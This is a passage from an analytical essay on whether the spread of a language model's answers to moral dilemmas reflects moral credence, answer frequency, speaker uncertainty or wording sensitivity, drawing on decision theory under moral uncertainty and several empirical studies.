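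A figure that passes these tests is stable, but it could still mean different things. If it is meant to be the share of people who would say Yes, researchers can check it against surveys. GPT-4o's distance of 0.22 on the Pew questions would be an error of 22 percentage points on a two-option question, enough to turn a 60% majority into a 38% minority. If the figure is meant to reflect the base model's split, researchers can compare the two over a few hundred dilemmas. If it is meant to be the chance that Yes is correct, there is no answer key to check it against.

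Factual questions have correct answers, so they offer an indirect test. A model whose stated confidence is well calibrated on facts has at least learned to use such numbers properly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' stated confidence was often too high. Asking for probabilities over all the candidate answers reduced the error on several sets of questions, but increased it for one small model on difficult mathematics. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) compared stated probabilities with the frequencies of repeated samples. The sampled frequencies were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini, but the stated probabilities were better calibrated for GPT-5.4-nano. Both measures therefore need testing on the particular model, and good calibration on facts wouldn't guarantee it on moral questions.

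The 60% figure should also affect what the model recommends. Telling the colleague might be a mistake that the friend could forgive, or it might end the friend's career. If the model is really only 60% in favour of telling her, it should change its advice when a wrong Yes would do much more harm than a wrong No. If it recommends telling her whatever the stakes, the figure isn't affecting its advice.

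## Does a base model's spread amount to moral uncertainty?

A base model that answers Yes in 60% of samples may be uncertain whether telling the colleague is right, as a person who is 60% confident would be. If so, training it to answer No 99% of the time removes that uncertainty, which may have been reasonable. But the 60% may only reflect how often people write Yes, in which case the training removes no moral doubt. Philosophers have worked out in some detail how a person whose credence is divided between moral views should decide, and we can compare the model's answers with what they recommend.

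### How a morally uncertain person should decide

You could know exactly what the friend did, what the colleague lost and how everyone will react, and still not know whether fairness to the colleague outweighs loyalty to the friend. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that there are distinctive norms for making decisions in this situation.

Suppose you have 60% credence in a view that puts fairness first, on which you should tell the colleague, and 40% in a view that puts loyalty first, on which you should keep quiet. One simple rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view you find most credible. Another, My Favourite Option, is to do whatever is most likely to be right. With only two views, both rules lead to telling the colleague.

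In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue against both rules and say you should consider how much is at stake on each view as well as how likely the view is. On their rule, each option has a choiceworthiness on each view, which is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. You then pick the option with the highest average, weighted by your credence in each view.

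Suppose also that the boss already suspects the truth, so speaking up would do only a little for fairness, and that you solemnly promised your friend to say nothing, so it would be a grave betrayal.

| | Fairness view (60%) | Loyalty view (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the colleague | 10 | −30 | −6 |
| Keep quiet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping quiet has the higher expected value, even though the loyalty view, which favours it, is less probable. Telling would have the higher expected value only if the stakes on the loyalty view were less than 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) those on the fairness view.

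A lottery that picks a verdict with 60/40 odds ignores the stakes. It would average 0.6 × (−6), or −3.6, worse than keeping quiet every time. The lottery also does badly when the stakes are equal, since with 10 units at stake on each view, telling scores 2 and the lottery scores 1.2. The lottery matches the best option only when the two options tie.

An agent with a 60/40 credence who followed this rule would give the same verdict every time. So a trained model that always answers No could still be morally uncertain, and we should not expect a morally uncertain agent that decides well to vary its verdicts as a base model does.

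The rule averages the 10 and the −30, but they come from different moral views, and nothing guarantees that their units match. A view with a credence of 1% could also determine the decision if the stakes on that view were enormous, a problem that philosophers call fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues devote chapters to both problems. They also argue that the right rule depends on how much information each view provides. When a view only ranks the options, there are no numbers to average, but they compare its ranking to a ballot that can still be counted.

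The parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom sketched in 2009 while working on the problem with Toby Ord, does not need a common scale. You imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, so fairness gets 60 seats and loyalty 40. The delegates bargain before they vote. The loyalty delegates might offer their votes on another question in exchange for silence about the promotion, or both sides might agree to give the friend a week to confess. To stop the majority from ignoring the minority, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if an option with 60% of the votes had a 60% chance of winning. In the actual vote, the option with the most votes always wins, so the parliament still reaches a single verdict.

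### Four readings of 60/40

A base model's spread might still be a sign of credence that the model acts on poorly. On this reading, the model has an internal state that works like 60% confidence that telling is right.

On the frequency reading, the split estimates how often writers say Yes after text like the prompt. Aboulalaâ takes this view of token probabilities in general.

On the speaker reading, the model is uncertain about who is writing. In the training data, an author's earlier sentences help to predict the later ones. The model might give a 60% probability to a blunt speaker who would tell the colleague and 40% to a discreet one who wouldn't, even though neither speaker has any doubts. This reading is compatible with the frequency reading, since a mixture of speakers produces an overall frequency.

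On the wording reading, the split comes from morally irrelevant features of the prompt, such as the order of the options or the choice between "inform her" and "let her know".

Two hypothetical models could both answer Yes 60% of the time on average over six wordings of the dilemma, but for different reasons. Model A answers Yes 60% of the time under every wording. A good argument for keeping quiet lowers its share of Yes, a bad one hardly does, and the model starts to recommend silence when new facts make the betrayal much worse. Model B always answers Yes under three of the wordings and only 20% of the time under the other three. Bad arguments change its answers as much as good ones do, and it recommends telling however serious the betrayal is. Model A's spread could be credence, whereas most of Model B's is sensitivity to wording.

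The table sets out roughly what each reading predicts when a researcher changes the prompt.

| Change | Credence | Frequency | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, new wording | No change | Little change, if people reply alike to both | Change if the wording suggests a different writer | Large change |
| Argument for keeping quiet | Fewer Yes answers, if the argument is good | Same change as in people's replies | Change if it suggests a different writer | No clear pattern |
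| Graver betrayal | Switch to keeping quiet past a threshold | Same change as in people's replies | Depends on the writer | No clear pattern |
| Signs that the writer prizes loyalty | No change | Change if such people reply differently | Large fall in Yes | No clear pattern |

Researchers could make the stakes test more precise. Someone with 60% credence in the fairness view and 40% in the loyalty view should switch to keeping quiet when the loyalty view's stakes exceed 1.5 times the fairness view's. At 80/20, the switch should come at 4 times. If a model's switching points rose like this with its share of Yes answers across many dilemmas, that share would function as credence does in decisions. The added stakes should matter on only one view, as a more solemn promise would. A threat to the friend's livelihood would be unsuitable because someone certain that only consequences matter would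 also respond to it.

A researcher could test whether the spread comes from uncertainty about the speaker by having the model answer two dilemmas about honesty and loyalty in the same text. If the model gives Yes a 60% probability on each dilemma and the answers are independent, they will agree 52% of the time. If the whole spread comes from uncertainty about the speaker, they should agree every time, because one person is answering both. The answers might also agree because the model repeats its previous answer, so the test should include some pairs in which the loyal answer is Yes to one dilemma and No to the other.

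The tests for credence are better at ruling it out than at establishing it. Thoughtful writers also respond to arguments and stakes, so a model that passed all the tests might only be predicting what such writers would say.

### What models do when the wording or the stakes change

The measures that Scherrer and colleagues used would distinguish Model A from Model B. Average entropy within a single wording is 0.97 bits for Model A and 0.36 bits for Model B. They score consistency across wordings as 1 minus the average KL divergence between each wording's split and the overall split. Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0.39, which is below their consistency threshold of 0.6.

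Among the real models, high overall uncertainty had different causes. The smallest models were less certain than the rest even on clear cases, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. Three small OpenAI models gave inconsistent answers when the order of the options or the template changed. The smallest models from Google and BigScience were consistent across forms but uncertain within each of them. An 80-million-parameter model is unlikely to have moral doubts about hitting a pedestrian, so a split that holds steady across wordings can also come from a model that barely understands the question.

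Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, varied both the wording and the stakes. They put nine released models in three roles:

- An environmental-monitoring agent can stop a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
- An onboarding agent can answer a customer's question about data directly, or just link to the privacy policy.

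Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and the researchers drew 100 samples for every combination at a temperature of 0.7.

The models were too sensitive to wording. At one level of stakes in one scenario, paraphrasing alone changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest such change was more than 50 points. These are worst cases, but no moral theory could justify such changes, because the paraphrases kept every morally relevant fact.

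The results on stakes were better. Averaged over the paraphrases, the rates nearly always moved in one direction or stayed flat as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. But GPT-5.4 recommended it least at the fourth price level and more often at the fifth. In the data scenario, most models disclosed the details at about the same rate whether they were an email address or medical records, and six of the nine models had rates near 50%.

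A model can therefore respond sensibly to stakes on average and still depend heavily on wording. Libert and colleagues suggest that the wording may obscure a stable policy, or that the model may have no policy apart from its responses to particular wordings. Their data fit both explanations. The response to price also isn't evidence of divided moral credence, because someone who cared only about the customer's welfare would stop recommending the upgrade as its price rose.

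Their scoring agrees with the theory of moral uncertainty on one point, because they count a rate near 50% as a failure but accept a model that consistently waits for a human decision. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measures this deferral. On dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, six models escalated the decision in 68% to 100% of cases. The paper interprets this as recognition that the dilemmas are uncertain. General caution about life-and-death choices would produce the same rates, so the result would be stronger evidence of recognition if the models escalated hard dilemmas more often than easy ones. The result does show that models can decline to decide when the task allows it, although in *Who Gets the Kidney?* models almost never chose to flip a coin.

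### Splitting entropy into parts

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, used 9,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to study uncertainty in 32 open models. They split the uncertainty into two parts:

total entropy = conditional entropy + mutual information

Conditional entropy is the average entropy of a model's answers to a single dilemma, and only this part of the total entropy could reflect doubt about a particular case. The other part, mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the dilemma. If a model answered Yes 60% of the time and No 40% of the time on every dilemma, its total entropy would be 0.97 bits, all of it conditional. If it always answered Yes on 60% of the dilemmas and always No on the rest, the total would be the same, but all of it would be mutual information, because the model's answer to any given dilemma would never vary.

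Studies of uncertainty in machine learning often use the mutual information between a model's answer and its parameters to estimate what the model doesn't know. The mutual information between the dilemma and the answer is a different quantity and doesn't capture this.

Confidence varied more between models than between kinds of dilemma. Most Gemma models were confident whatever the dilemma, and Llama models tended to be less so. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are divided over whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both questions. This counts against interpreting these models' spread as moral credence, since a moral credence should depend on the moral question.

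The researchers then made the models less predictable by randomly switching off some of their attention weights as they answered. At the higher of two rates, 24 of the 32 models came closer to human preferences. Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, though their own measurements make this doubtful. Mutual information increased, but conditional entropy hardly changed, so on average the models were no less certain about individual dilemmas.

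A weaker position bias might explain this. If the researchers compute total entropy over case numbers, as their equations suggest, a model that tends to pick "Case 1" whatever the case describes has low total entropy. Weakening that bias would raise total entropy and mutual information, and could bring the model's choices closer to people's, without any increase in moral uncertainty.

None of these four studies compares a base model with its trained version, so they can't show whether a base model's spread does any better on the tests.

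### Calibration without an answer key

The best argument for the credence reading comes from factual questions. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and became less so after post-training. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that DPO made a model more overconfident.

These results suggest that a base model's probabilities can indicate how likely an answer is to be true. If training on text produces something like sensible confidence about chemistry, it could do the same for ethics. Post-training would then damage a useful signal in both subjects, but we couldn't observe the damage in ethics because there is no answer key.

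But good calibration on exam questions has a simpler explanation. Answers to exam questions in the training data are usually correct, so a model that accurately predicts the next text will also be well calibrated about the truth. The text after a moral dilemma is some writer's opinion, so the same skill at prediction would make the model well calibrated about what people say, which is the frequency reading.

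Even if we treated writers' opinions as evidence about what is right, a 60/40 split wouldn't justify a 60/40 credence. Suppose a thousand writers judged the dilemma independently, each with a 55% chance of being right, and 600 said Yes. Someone who began undecided should then be almost certain of Yes. Writers influence one another, so the real evidence is much weaker, but there is still no general reason for the right credence in Yes to equal the share of writers who said Yes.

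Several researchers have used people's judgments in place of an answer key. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* examines calibration by comparing models' judgments with people's, and finds them poorly aligned in morally ambiguous cases. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) studied how people label moral values in texts. They found that a RoBERTa classifier matched the variation in people's labels better when they trained it with a soft loss, which uses the spread of labels instead of a single correct one. Calibration of this kind means agreement with a population, so it can support the frequency reading but not the credence reading.

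Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, went further and built an answer key from annotators who disagreed. Their statistical model estimates how reliable each annotator is and, from that, the probability that each label is correct. The labels record which moral values a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, and an annotator can miss one. To build a key for the promotion dilemma in the same way, we would have to assume something many people would reject: that everyone is trying to detect the same moral truth and that some of those who disagree have made a mistake.

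### What is right and what people do

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests whether models distinguish a moral judgment from a prediction. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the culprit may be anyone from a stranger to a family member. Six released models answered three versions of the question: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it? Each version had 432 prompts, covering four levels of severity and four of closeness to the culprit.

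The median rate of reporting was above 90% for every model when the question was what is right, but much lower when the question was what people do. Answers to the second question depended heavily on how serious the crime was and how close the relationship was. In one case, a best friend was breaking into a house. o3-mini answered that reporting the friend would be right, citing theft and justice, but that people wouldn't do it, citing loyalty and betrayal. When asked what they themselves would do, the models gave answers closer to their judgments of what is right.

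The models can therefore give a moral verdict that differs from their prediction of behaviour. This rules out the simplest version of the frequency reading, in which a model calls something right because people commonly do it. But a model might still call something right because writers commonly say it is, and most writers may well say that one should report a burglar. Researchers could test this version by adding a fourth question, about what most people say is right, and looking for dilemmas where the answer differs from the model's own verdict.

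The paper criticises the models' decisions as rigid because they follow moral rules and ignore the social sensitivity in the models' own predictions. This isn't obviously a fault, since it isn't inconsistent to report a burglar while expecting that most people wouldn't.

### From answer frequencies to confidence

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who say a model is 60% confident usually mean it literally. They also argue that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that the usual ways of measuring credences may fail even if models have them.

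Some evidence that language models have credences comes from their internal activations. Researchers can train a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether a statement is true. The probe does better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. But Keeling and Street point out that the model may not hold this information as a belief, or in degrees. Such evidence would be harder to get for contested moral claims, because a probe needs examples with known answers.

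A further problem with sampling a model many times and counting its answers is that the count depends on the temperature and cut-offs the user chooses, whereas a credence would have to be in the model's weights. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no cut-off would avoid this distortion. Even then, they find no mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's credence in it. In the promotion dilemma, for example, an agent with 60% credence in the fairness view might rightly answer No every time.

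Token probabilities apply to words and credences apply to propositions, so token probabilities don't solve the problem. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of saying Yes helps. But if a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", part of the uncertainty is in the probabilities and part is in the meaning of "probably", and there is no obvious way to combine them.

Economists often use a less demanding notion of credence, on which a person's credences are whatever numbers explain their choices. Keeling and Street set this notion aside because researchers who attribute confidence to models rarely offer choices as evidence. The stakes test would supply that evidence. If a model switched answers at 1.5 times the stakes on a 60/40 dilemma and at 4 times on an 80/20 one, it would have credences in this sense, whatever was happening inside it. Until someone runs such a test on base models,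 the frequency, speaker and wording readings explain the spread with fewer assumptions.

### What training removes under each reading

If the spread is credence, narrowing it can be right. A person who is 60% confident of a view should become more confident after hearing good arguments for it, or after learning that many careful people reached it independently. Reward training has the mathematical form of such an update, but is justified as one only if β matches the weight of the evidence. If 55% of raters choose Yes and each is independently right 55% of the time, the right β is 0.1 for 100 raters and 0.01 for 1,000. Developers choose β for other reasons, and raters who follow the same guidelines aren't independent, so a match would be a coincidence.

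Agreement between models doesn't show whether an update was justified either. In the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all strongly favoured telling the colleague about the promotion. Across the ambiguous dilemmas, the correlation between any two of these models was at least 0.75. The four may have converged on better answers, or their developers may have used similar raters and guidelines.

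A justified update would also leave some doubt where the evidence is weak. The model could still give the same verdict each time it is asked the same question, as a good decision rule requires. But its advice should change when the stakes or the arguments change, and any confidence it states should reflect the remaining doubt. Training that removed these behaviours would eliminate moral uncertainty even if the verdicts had never varied.

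If the spread records what people write rather than the model's own doubt, losing it removes information about moral disagreement but doesn't make the model more dogmatic. The base checkpoint still has that information, and a trained model may be able to describe the disagreement when a user asks. Users who ask for a verdict, however, will see less of the range of human opinion.

If the spread is uncertainty about who is speaking, post-training resolves it by making the speaker an assistant with a settled character. Some narrowing is then intended, since a user who asks an assistant for advice doesn't want a reply from a randomly chosen person. The narrowing should be judged by whether the character's moral views are defensible and whether the model can still express other people's views when a user asks it to.

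If the spread is sensitivity to wording, removing it is an improvement, but training can make the answers look settled without removing the sensitivity. Suppose training made Model B answer Yes every time under three wordings and No every time under the other three. Anyone who sampled it repeatedly with one wording would get the same answer every time, but that answer would depend entirely on the wording.
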